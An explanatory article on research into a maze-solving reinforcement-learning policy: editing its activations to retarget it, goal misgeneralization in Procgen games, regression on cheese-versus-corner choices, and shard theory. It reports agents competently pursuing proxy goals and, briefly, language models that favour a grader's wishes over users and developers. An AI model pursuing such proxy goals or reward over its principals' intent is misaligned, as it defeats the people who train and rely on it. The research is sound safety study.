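# Retargeting maze-solving networks by editing their goal activations

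## What is the maze-solving agent, and what does it mean to retarget it?

A maze-solving policy network is a neural network that takes a picture of a maze and outputs a probability for each move that a character in the maze could make next. The network discussed here steers a cartoon mouse that is supposed to find a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that stay competent in new situations but head for the wrong place, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the inside of the trained network and changed where the mouse went, without further training, by altering a few of the numbers the network computes when choosing a move. Retargeting an agent means making it head for a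 chosen place by changing these intermediate numbers while it runs.

Much of this toy agent's appeal is that anyone can look at a maze and tell where the mouse is going. But the network that controls the mouse has 3.5 million parameters, far too many for a person to understand by reading them.

### The maze

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of sixteen simple video games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built the games at OpenAI to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorize levels. A program generates each level from a random number, called its seed, so new levels are practically unlimited. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did well on those but much worse on new ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The mouse's network trained on 100,000, so it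 probably doesn't rely on remembered routes to solve an unfamiliar maze.

Each maze sits on a 25 by 25 grid of squares, each either wall or open floor. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to the full 25 by 25, and padding fills the rest of the grid around the smaller ones. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner of the maze and has one piece of cheese to find. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

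Procgen lays out the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every cell walled off from its neighbors, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. The resulting maze has no loops and no sealed-off areas, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two open squares, and at any fork exactly one branch leads to a given destination. If the mouse takes a wrong turn, it has to walk back. This makes the maze a convenient test bed, because the right move toward any destination is unambiguous.

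At each step, the network's only input is a 64-by-64-pixel color image of the entire maze, including the mouse and cheese. Each maze square is about two and a half pixels wide. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out that nothing relevant is hidden from the player, so the current image is enough to work out the best next move. The same paper reports that the mouse has 500 steps to reach the cheese.

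### The network and its training

Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. The game gives a reward of +10 when the mouse reaches the cheese, which also ends the episode, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the moves that led there more probable. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each round of updates can shift the agent's behavior, and trained for 200 million steps. Training mildly favored short routes because it discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese fifty steps away counted for about 9.5 instead of 10.

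In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues instead trained fifteen networks, and for network number *n*, the game put the cheese on a random open square among the top-right *n* by *n* squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, for which the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, called the historical goal region. After training, the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse then sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes ignores it and goes to the top right.

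The network is a fairly ordinary image-processing network with fifteen convolutional layers, which are explained below. It is a version of a design called IMPALA, from which Langosco and colleagues removed the parts that carry information from one time step to the next, so it has no memory. At each step it computes its probabilities from the current picture alone, and the mouse's next move is drawn from those probabilities. Removing memory hurts performance little here, since Cobbe and colleagues found that networks without it perform about as well as networks with it in the standard Procgen games.

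### What happens between the picture and the move

For example, suppose the maze is a single corridor of five squares, with the mouse in the middle and the cheese at the left end. The input is the row [1, 0, 0, 0, 0], where 1 means cheese and 0 means no cheese.

A convolution slides a small filter along this row. Suppose the filter is 1, 2, 1. At each square, the network multiplies the left neighbor by 1, the square itself by 2 and the right neighbor by 1, then adds the results, treating anything beyond the ends of the corridor as 0. The first square gives 2, the second gives 1, and the others give 0. The output is again a map of the corridor, with one number for each of the five squares, and such a map is called a channel. A second filter would produce a second channel, perhaps one that responds to walls.

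The numbers 1, 2, 1 are weights. The network learns them during training, and they then stay the same for every corridor. The numbers 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 are activations, which the network recomputes for each input, so they change when the cheese moves.

A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so the layers only have to supply a correction to the input. In the corridor, adding the original row to the output of the convolution gives 3, 1, 0, 0, 0. To get a move, the last step adds up the activations on each side of the mouse, giving a score of 4 for the left and 0 for the right. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability of about 98% for going left. The whole run from input to probabilities is one forward pass.

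| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (mouse) | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the convolution | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding the input back | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After an edit to square 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The real network does the same kind of thing in two dimensions, with more layers. It has three large blocks in a row. Each begins with a convolution, then halves the resolution of the map by keeping only the largest number in each small neighborhood, and then applies two residual blocks with two convolutions each, which makes fifteen convolutions in all. Between convolutions, the network sets negative numbers to zero, because otherwise a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single one. The three large blocks shrink the map from 64 by 64 to 32 by 32, then to 16 by 16 and finally to 8 by 8. After the last block, the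 network unrolls everything into one long list and passes it through layers in which any part of the maze can directly affect any move.

The layer that matters most for retargeting is about halfway through the network, after the first residual block of the second large block. It has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations each, or 32,768 in total. Each channel is still a map of the maze, but coarser than the game grid, with each activation covering a patch about one and a half squares wide. An activation near the top left of a channel corresponds to the top left of the picture, so a researcher can pick a spot in the maze and find the matching activation.

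### How an edit works

To edit the network's activations, a researcher stops the forward pass at a chosen layer, changes some of them, and runs the remaining layers on the altered values. Suppose the activations in the corridor are 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the researcher changes the last one to 6. The left side still scores 4, but the right side now scores 6, so the probability of going right rises from about 2% to about 88%. The mouse usually heads for the empty square at the right end, even though the input still shows cheese at the left end and the weights haven't changed.

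Instead of overwriting a single activation, one can add or subtract a whole set of them. In the corridor network, subtracting the activations without the cheese from those with it gives 3, 1, 0, 0, 0. Subtracting this difference from a run with the cheese present leaves only zeros, so the mouse is equally likely to go either way. Because this mouse never moves, the subtraction exactly cancels the cheese's effect. In the real maze, the researchers compute the difference once, with the mouse at its starting square, and keep subtracting it as the mouse moves, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to cancel that effect.

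Mini and colleagues made both kinds of edit to the maze network. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value was often enough to draw the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. The network has no memory, so an edit affects only one forward pass. To steer the mouse along a whole route, the researcher has to repeat the edit at every step, and the old behavior returns once the edits stop. Retraining instead changes the weights, and so every later forward pass. Moving the cheese changes the picture and everything the network computes from it, while an edit halfway through the network leaves the real cheese in view and the earlier layers unchanged.

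### Two readings of a successful edit

If an edit makes the mouse go where the researcher intended, at least two quite different things could be happening inside the network.

One is general search, which johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, describes as an internal process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. A textbook example for mazes starts at the mouse, marks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the destination, then traces the route back. It works equally well for any destination. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a narrower definition, which requires the system to look through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on an objective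 represented inside it. *Searching for Search* notes that researchers do not really know what "search" covers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), for instance, uses the word only for comparing several lines of play, not for working out a single line in advance. If the maze network contains a general search, the edited activation holds the destination. A clean edit should then bring the mouse to any open square, even if the route first leads away from it.

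The other is a goal-conditioned heuristic, a learned rule that maps a goal location and some local cues to a move without comparing possible plans. The corridor network is one, since it only adds up what lies on either side. Engineers also build networks that work this way on purpose. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a goal-conditioned policy as one that receives the current state and a goal and acts to achieve that goal. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) trained a simple example to compare with planners that search. That network takes in readings of the agent's own position, now and at the goal, and outputs the next thirty actions at once. In a maze, the rule might be to prefer whichever branch points toward the goal, with a standing bias toward up and right. Changing the goal location given to such a rule changes the moves it produces.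 The rule may well fail, though, when the correct route starts by leading away from the goal.

Watching the mouse reach the right square a few times is not enough to tell these apart. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system optimizes depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from its behavior. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the original training experiments, state that their work does not show or address learned optimization of this kind.

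The difference between search and heuristics matters to anyone who hopes to read or change a trained system's goal by looking inside it. If a network runs a general search, its goal is stored somewhere. Reading that goal would help predict what the system does in untested situations, and overwriting it would turn all of the system's skill toward the new goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes aligning an AI this way, by finding its internal search process and pointing it at a better target. A network that relies on a heuristic may have no such goal. The activation that tracks the cheese would be one input among several, and the tendency to head for the top right might be spread over weights that the edit doesn't change. A researcher could then move the mouse by editing that activation and still learn little about where it will go in the next maze.

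## Why do agents trained in generated games pursue the wrong goal?

### Definition

When a trained agent does badly in an unfamiliar situation, it has often stopped acting competently, and it gets stuck, walks in circles or moves at random. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still finds its way around and avoids hazards, but it earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for what the reward function rewards and "behavioral objective" for what the agent appears to optimize. The two can differ even when the reward function contains no mistake, as with the mouse, which was rewarded only for reaching the cheese.

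Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent agent. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing a goal. For each possible goal, one computes how probable the observed path would be for an agent pursuing it, then averages over the goals. The second is that the agent is a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into a move, and one averages over the possible rules in the same way. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation.

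The researchers checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Their devices could observe only the type of cell directly ahead. A path that went straight to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation. For a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route, the probability that a goal-directed agent had produced it was about 7%.

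This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the games the researchers relied on observing the agents' behavior. The definition also covers only behavior, so it doesn't distinguish a general search from a heuristic.

### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a platform game from the same Procgen collection as the mazes. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. After training, they moved it to random reachable places. The agent generally went past the coin to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as well as before.

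An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often a policy that ignores the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may still have influenced it somewhat.

The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right, because the coin always lay beside a wall. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

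The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic helps train the policy but doesn't choose moves. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with a permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. So the critic fits "go to the wall" and the policy fits "move right", although they share most of one network and learned from the same rewards. Inferring this agent's goal from its critic would therefore have led to wrong predictions about its behavior.

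### Cheese in the corner

In the simplest version of the maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers then placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner.

They ran no equivalent of the permeable wall test here, and they acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents do. In most mazes, the mouse would end up in much the same place whether its objective was "go to the corner" or "prefer up and right." The two objectives should lead to different behavior when the way to the corner first leads down or left, and so should a search and a heuristic.

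### Lines, gems and color channels

In the other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere, so the agent couldn't rely on position. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the only path to the gem passed through the line. The agent seemed to have learned to go to the yellow object.

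That description was too human. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels made the lines vanish about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colors so that both shapes stayed visible, fixed the mazes at 5 by 5 squares and removed the dead ends. Then they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels.

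Most of these agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. This is probably because the network receives the picture as three grids, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone. A green line looks exactly like the training line in the green grid, but of the two objects, only the gem appears in the red grid.

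To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. These choices accounted for a little over half of the variation in how the same agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Much of the apparent preference for color therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of channel, which can change from one training run to the next.

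Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. A result from a single trained network may therefore be weak evidence about others trained the same way.

### Keys and chests

In the last of Langosco and colleagues' four games, the agent collects keys in a maze and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest brings a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and an agent that collected every key did well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

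There the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top right of the screen, while chests remained unopened. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Unlike the corner, keys were an imperfect substitute for the reward, because collecting a key gave no reward by itself. But keys helped the agent get the reward, and it came across them more often than it opened chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute when it is simpler to detect than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback.

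### Why varied levels are not enough

All these agents kept their skills because they trained on a huge variety of levels. But if the cheese is in the corner of every maze, a mouse that goes to the cheese and a mouse that goes to the corner take the same path and collect the same reward, however much the layouts vary. The training algorithm relies only on rewards, so they don't favor either goal, and which one the agent learns depends on what this kind of network learns most easily. Similarly, training on a million mazes that all contain a yellow line rewards the agent equally for pursuing the color or the shape.

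Varying the goal itself helps, but the amount of variation needed differs between games. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement reduced it further. In the maze game, networks trained with a larger region where the cheese could appear were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

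*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a little variation in the cheese's position may not be enough. Suppose each level's total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may well produce this mouse. In general, training can still produce the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates.

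They rebuilt three such games as simple grids and varied the share of training levels in which the misleading cue and the real goal were separated. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, a mouse trained mostly with cheese in the corner kept pursuing the wrong goal until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The share required was also about 10% in the game with keys and chests, but 1% was enough when the misleading cue was a dish that usually lay under the cheese.

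### Predicting what an agent will pursue

If training leaves the goal ambiguous, it would be useful to predict which goal a given agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 8 by 8 mazes where the goals were colored shapes, such as a red cross or a black ring. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each on one of eight second goals, for a total of 108 agents. For a later part of the study, they added agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

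Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and ran 100 episodes per pair. The agents mostly chose consistently between these objects, though nothing in training required them to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

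Shape generally mattered more than color. Agents were drawn most strongly to crosses and least to black, perhaps because the walls were also black. The attraction to a feature also depended on which other feature it was paired with. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. The overall preference for shape conflicts with the yellow gem result, so neither looks like a general rule for such networks. The preference probably depends heavily on how the objects are drawn.

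After training on the second goal, agents still valued features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young predict all this with a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates training on ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The method uses these numbers to compute a value *v* for each object from its color and shape. When the maze contains one object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it before time runs out is *e^v* / (1 + *e^v*). With two objects, the probability for each is its *e^v* divided by 1 plus the sum of both objects' *e^v*.

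The method simulates a stage of training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make reaching the goal more probable. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, keeps the value from growing without limit. The value settles at 1/τ, which is about 1.4 for the fitted τ of 0.698, and the simulated agent then reaches its goal about 80% of the time. The second stage starts with the numbers from the end of the first.

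In a simplified example, each feature has its own number, which starts at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross has to raise the sum of the red and cross numbers to 1.4, so each rises to 0.7. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies 0.7 of the required 1.4, so red and diamond each gain half of the missing 0.7.

| Simulated training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
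|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red diamond only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The cross keeps its value, red gains value, and the diamond ends up with half of what it would have had without the earlier training. Brown and Young saw this pattern in the real agents. The full method adds a table of numbers that makes the values of some features change faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the values of others, so that training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive. The method has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents and fitted to their observed choices.

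In pairs with a clear favorite, the method predicted the right object 87.7% of the time when its predictions also covered episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and 79.0% of the time when Brown and Young left that outcome out. A version that used only the last training stage was right 77.3% and 71.7% of the time, so an agent's history matters. The order of the stages matters much less, since a version without this information did almost as well as the full method. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted outcomes for agents with two stages, with about half the error of assuming that all outcomes were equally likely.

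These results all come from one type of network in one type of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied a lot by seed alone, so some of the remaining error may be chance variation that no description of the training could predict.

### Preventing the failure

The strongest result on prevention also comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare levels have little effect on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a lot when it isn't, however rare such levels are.

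They proved that this rules out goal misgeneralization if the training works as intended. An ideal mouse that sees the whole maze could have zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A mouse trained to within 0.01 of that minimum has an expected regret of at most 0.01 in every level, including those where the cheese and the corner are far apart.

In practice, a second process looks for levels where the agent's regret seems high and feeds them back into training. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, this process keeps selecting levels with the cheese away from the corner. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every tested method of this kind worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The best combination worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in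 100,000.

But that combination relied on an algorithm that solves each level to find the best possible reward, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks. Without it, the program has to estimate the best possible reward from what the agent has achieved so far. In keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the regret for those levels, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

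The approach also needs a way to produce levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is still correct in those levels. If the original levels never separate the goals, the search has to create levels that do, for instance by moving the cheese. Where that is impossible, the agent could ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested this. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley research center CHAI, reports that asking for help mostly works but that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

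More varied training might also produce a different unintended goal. Going for corners or colors stops earning reward once levels vary enough, but seeking reward itself can work in any environment. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes an agent more likely to end up reasoning about how to get reward. Language models provide some related evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. But the experiment doesn't test the toy model's prediction, because it compared lengths of training rather than levels of diversity.

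## What decides whether this agent goes to the cheese or to the corner?

### The decision square

In some mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so a mouse heading for either one takes the same path. In others, the two paths are the same until they split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

The researchers ran the network once through each of 10,000 randomly sampled mazes. They then dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the historical goal region, to see how the mouse behaves in situations unlike training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time. So this mouse usually goes to the cheese, unlike the one trained with its cheese always exactly in the corner.

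The mouse's choices can look odd, though. In their first post of results, Mini and colleagues show a maze where the mouse takes a four-square detour to get the cheese, and another where it won't take a two-square detour. The main difference is that the cheese in the second maze is farther from the top-right corner.

### Predicting the choice

The researchers used logistic regression to find out which features of a maze matter to whether the mouse reaches the cheese. This method multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e^−s*). A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the mouse reaches the cheese, and a score of 2 means 88%. If a distance has a negative weight, the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is large. The researchers fitted the weights to 80% of the mazes and tested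 the predictions on the rest.

They started with eleven features. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the top-right corner, measured either in a straight line or in steps through the maze. The eleventh was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom left of the whole grid. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Six features gave more accurate predictions than that on their own, and all six measure how far the cheese is from the decision square or from the top right. The distance from the decision square to the top right was useless on its own.

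Mini and colleagues settled on three features, which together predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. All three have negative weights.

| Feature | Accuracy with this feature alone | Accuracy with only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right corner | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

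The regression is wrong in about 18% of mazes instead of 29%. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because the mouse's moves are random draws from the network's probabilities and each maze had only one run.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, since accuracy falls by 6.5 points without it. Dropping either of the other two lowers accuracy by less than a point. Those two have a correlation of 0.886, so each can largely replace the other.

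The training reward depended only on whether the mouse reached the cheese and how many steps it took, so an agent that pursued only that reward would ignore the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line and thirty steps away through the maze. The network also sees the whole maze at once, so distant cheese isn't hidden from it. If straight-line distance still affects where the mouse goes among mazes with the same number of steps to the cheese, the network is responding to how close the cheese looks.

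The distance from the cheese to the corner should be irrelevant for the same reason, but the evidence that it influences the agent is much stronger. Even the number of steps should hardly matter, because training discounted later rewards only mildly and gave no reward for reaching an empty corner.

### How reliable are the three features?

When features are closely correlated, a regression can give them misleading weights. Suppose two distances are almost always equal. Weights of −1 and 0 then predict about as well as weights of −3 and +2, although the +2 seems to imply that the mouse prefers one of the distances to be longer. A reader raised this problem in response to the first post.

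The researchers therefore refitted the regression with all six useful features on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the three features in the table had weights that never changed sign. The researchers also repeated the analysis on another 10,000 mazes and on 200 random subsets of the features, and report that their conclusions held. However, in the discussion of the first post, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, reported some exceptions. The weight on the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign in a few of the subsets, and in the second batch of mazes the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese sometimes did not help.

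A stable sign doesn't show that a feature causes the choice, but there is better evidence for the number of steps. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network became far less likely to choose the cheese. Its probabilities at the decision square itself changed, so the extra chances for a random wrong move on a longer route can't be the only reason the mouse reaches distant cheese less often.

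Monte M, another member of the team, mapped how often the mouse found cheese at each offset from the corner. The mouse's success was clearly related to the distance between the cheese and the corner, but not linearly, and Monte M noted that this isn't direct evidence of causation. A logistic regression can only approximate such a relationship because it assumes that each extra square of distance changes the score by the same amount.

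The researchers also ran the regression on networks trained with other cheese regions, from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out two smaller regions because those networks never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In all thirteen networks, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was many steps away or far from the corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was a much less reliable predictor. Its weight was exactly zero in three networks, almost zero in two and positive in one.

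Straight-line distance may still have an effect despite these zeros. The regression included a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, and when two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the other. Still, straight-line distance has the weakest support of the features, even though it would be the most informative about how the network works. Mini and colleagues suspect that it influences the choice, but are more cautious about it than about the number of steps.

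The first post listed a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top right. With this feature included, the regression was 83.3% accurate, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese" in that set of mazes. The mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was far away. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a decision square far from the corner looks less like the places where the mouse found cheese in training. They later judged the effect a statistical artifact.

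Mini and colleagues may have dismissed distance to the corner too quickly. One reader pointed out to them that if distant cheese is less attractive, a distant corner should be too, which would make the mouse choose the cheese more often. Distance to the corner doesn't predict the mouse's choice on its own, but mazes with a distant corner may differ in other ways that make the cheese harder to reach, which could hide the effect. The regression can't confirm that the effect exists, and nobody reports editing mazes to test it.

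### When the mouse goes to neither

The regression records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. In some mazes, a mouse that misses the cheese also stops well short of the corner. The researchers had expected the mouse to have a cheese goal and a corner goal, and they admit they first dismissed such mazes as exceptions. They later concluded that the mouse's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right."

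*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 follow-up on the same network, examined the corner goal in a maze with no walls and no cheese. Near the edges, the network clearly favored moves toward the top right. In the middle it had no clear preference, although an agent pursuing only the corner should head there from anywhere.

Adding cheese to the empty maze mostly changed the network's preferred moves near the cheese. In tests that moved the mouse farther away along the diagonal, the cheese's effect on the network's later layers had largely faded by about four squares. Yet a probe, a small model trained to read a fact from a network's activations, could detect almost perfectly from most layers whether the maze contained cheese. So the network registers the presence of cheese even when the cheese is too far away to have much effect on its moves.

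These tests covered only one network and one maze size, and an open floor is very different from the corridors the network trained in. In real mazes, the cheese can influence the mouse from farther away. But the results make it less likely that a failure to detect distant cheese explains why the mouse ignores it.

### Shard theory

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This interpretation comes from shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), CHAI's summary of the theory, describes values as shards, which are influences on decisions that rewards have formed and certain contexts activate. For example, if you tell a joke and enjoy seeing your friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and you become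 more likely to think that way around friends.

During training, the mouse received its reward when it was close to the cheese and the cheese was close to the top right corner. If a reward strengthens whatever the network was doing in the context where it received the reward, training should produce a tendency to seek cheese that is strongest under those conditions. The mouse should then lose interest as the cheese gets farther from it or from the corner, and all three features suggest that it does.

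The mouse learned a tendency to go to the top right, even though that tendency alone would not maximize reward. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earned equal reward when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, but with a 5 by 5 training region, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there often misses the cheese. Turner uses this result to argue against the common view that reinforcement learning selects for policies that maximize reward, and that the network's built-in tendencies matter only when several policies earn equally much. If that view were right, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

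One reader of the argument asked whether anyone holds this view. The reader argued that if reward came first and everything else only broke ties, a network that memorized its training data would almost always win out, and the reader had never seen anyone predict that. Turner directed the argument at extremely confident versions of the view, and it works against those, but few researchers seem to hold them.

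The argument also doesn't show that the network has separate goals. The network could follow a single rule, going toward the top right until the cheese is near and then going to the cheese. This rule would collect the reward in training about as well as pure cheese-seeking, because the cheese is always near the top right. Outside training, it would send the mouse past distant cheese and toward the corner. Whether we describe this as two goals that depend on context or as one rule with two steps, the choices at the decision square are the same. A precise definition of a shard would help, but *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* notes that the theory doesn't yet have one.

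The mouse may instead have one goal, the cheese, and not be very good at pursuing it in unfamiliar mazes. The regression can't rule this out. Predictable choices show that the network isn't picking a goal at random, but such an agent would also fail in predictable places, such as mazes where the cheese is far away.

Lack of skill doesn't explain everything, though. The mouse reached the cheese in almost every training maze, so it should easily find a route to cheese two squares off its path. When it ignores such cheese, it usually walks competently toward the top right instead of getting stuck or wandering. A defender of the single-goal view could reply that the mouse's skill at reaching cheese works only near the top right. But a cheese goal that is active only near the top right would produce the same behavior, so one has to look inside the network to distinguish the two explanations.

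If better training methods produced a mouse that always went to the cheese after training on the same mazes, the mixture of goals would look more like a sign of weakness than a general feature of trained agents. One reader was willing to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that finds the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner expected such an agent to sometimes miss the cheese too.

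### What people predicted beforehand

It's easy to find a theory convincing after seeing results that fit it, so the researchers wrote down predictions during the project. Before they published any results, Turner (online name TurnTrout) also asked readers to make public forecasts, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*.

The researchers' most notable prediction was that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the number of steps. They say they derived this from shard theory, and testing it was the one behavioral experiment Turner proposed before the project began. The prediction held in the main analysis, but the feature sometimes failed in the second batch of mazes and often had little or no weight in other networks, so this risky prediction has only modest support.

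TurnTrout promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, but the series index, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), lists four posts and no retrospective. Without it, outsiders can't count how many of the team's predictions failed.

The readers' forecasts, which are public, included one on whether the network had a single objective that it plans for, several goals activated by context, or something weirder. Four readers put the probability of a single objective at 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The reader who said 80% had been studying a network trained on another Procgen game. Two of the others put most of their probability on "something weirder", and one put 60% on several goals.

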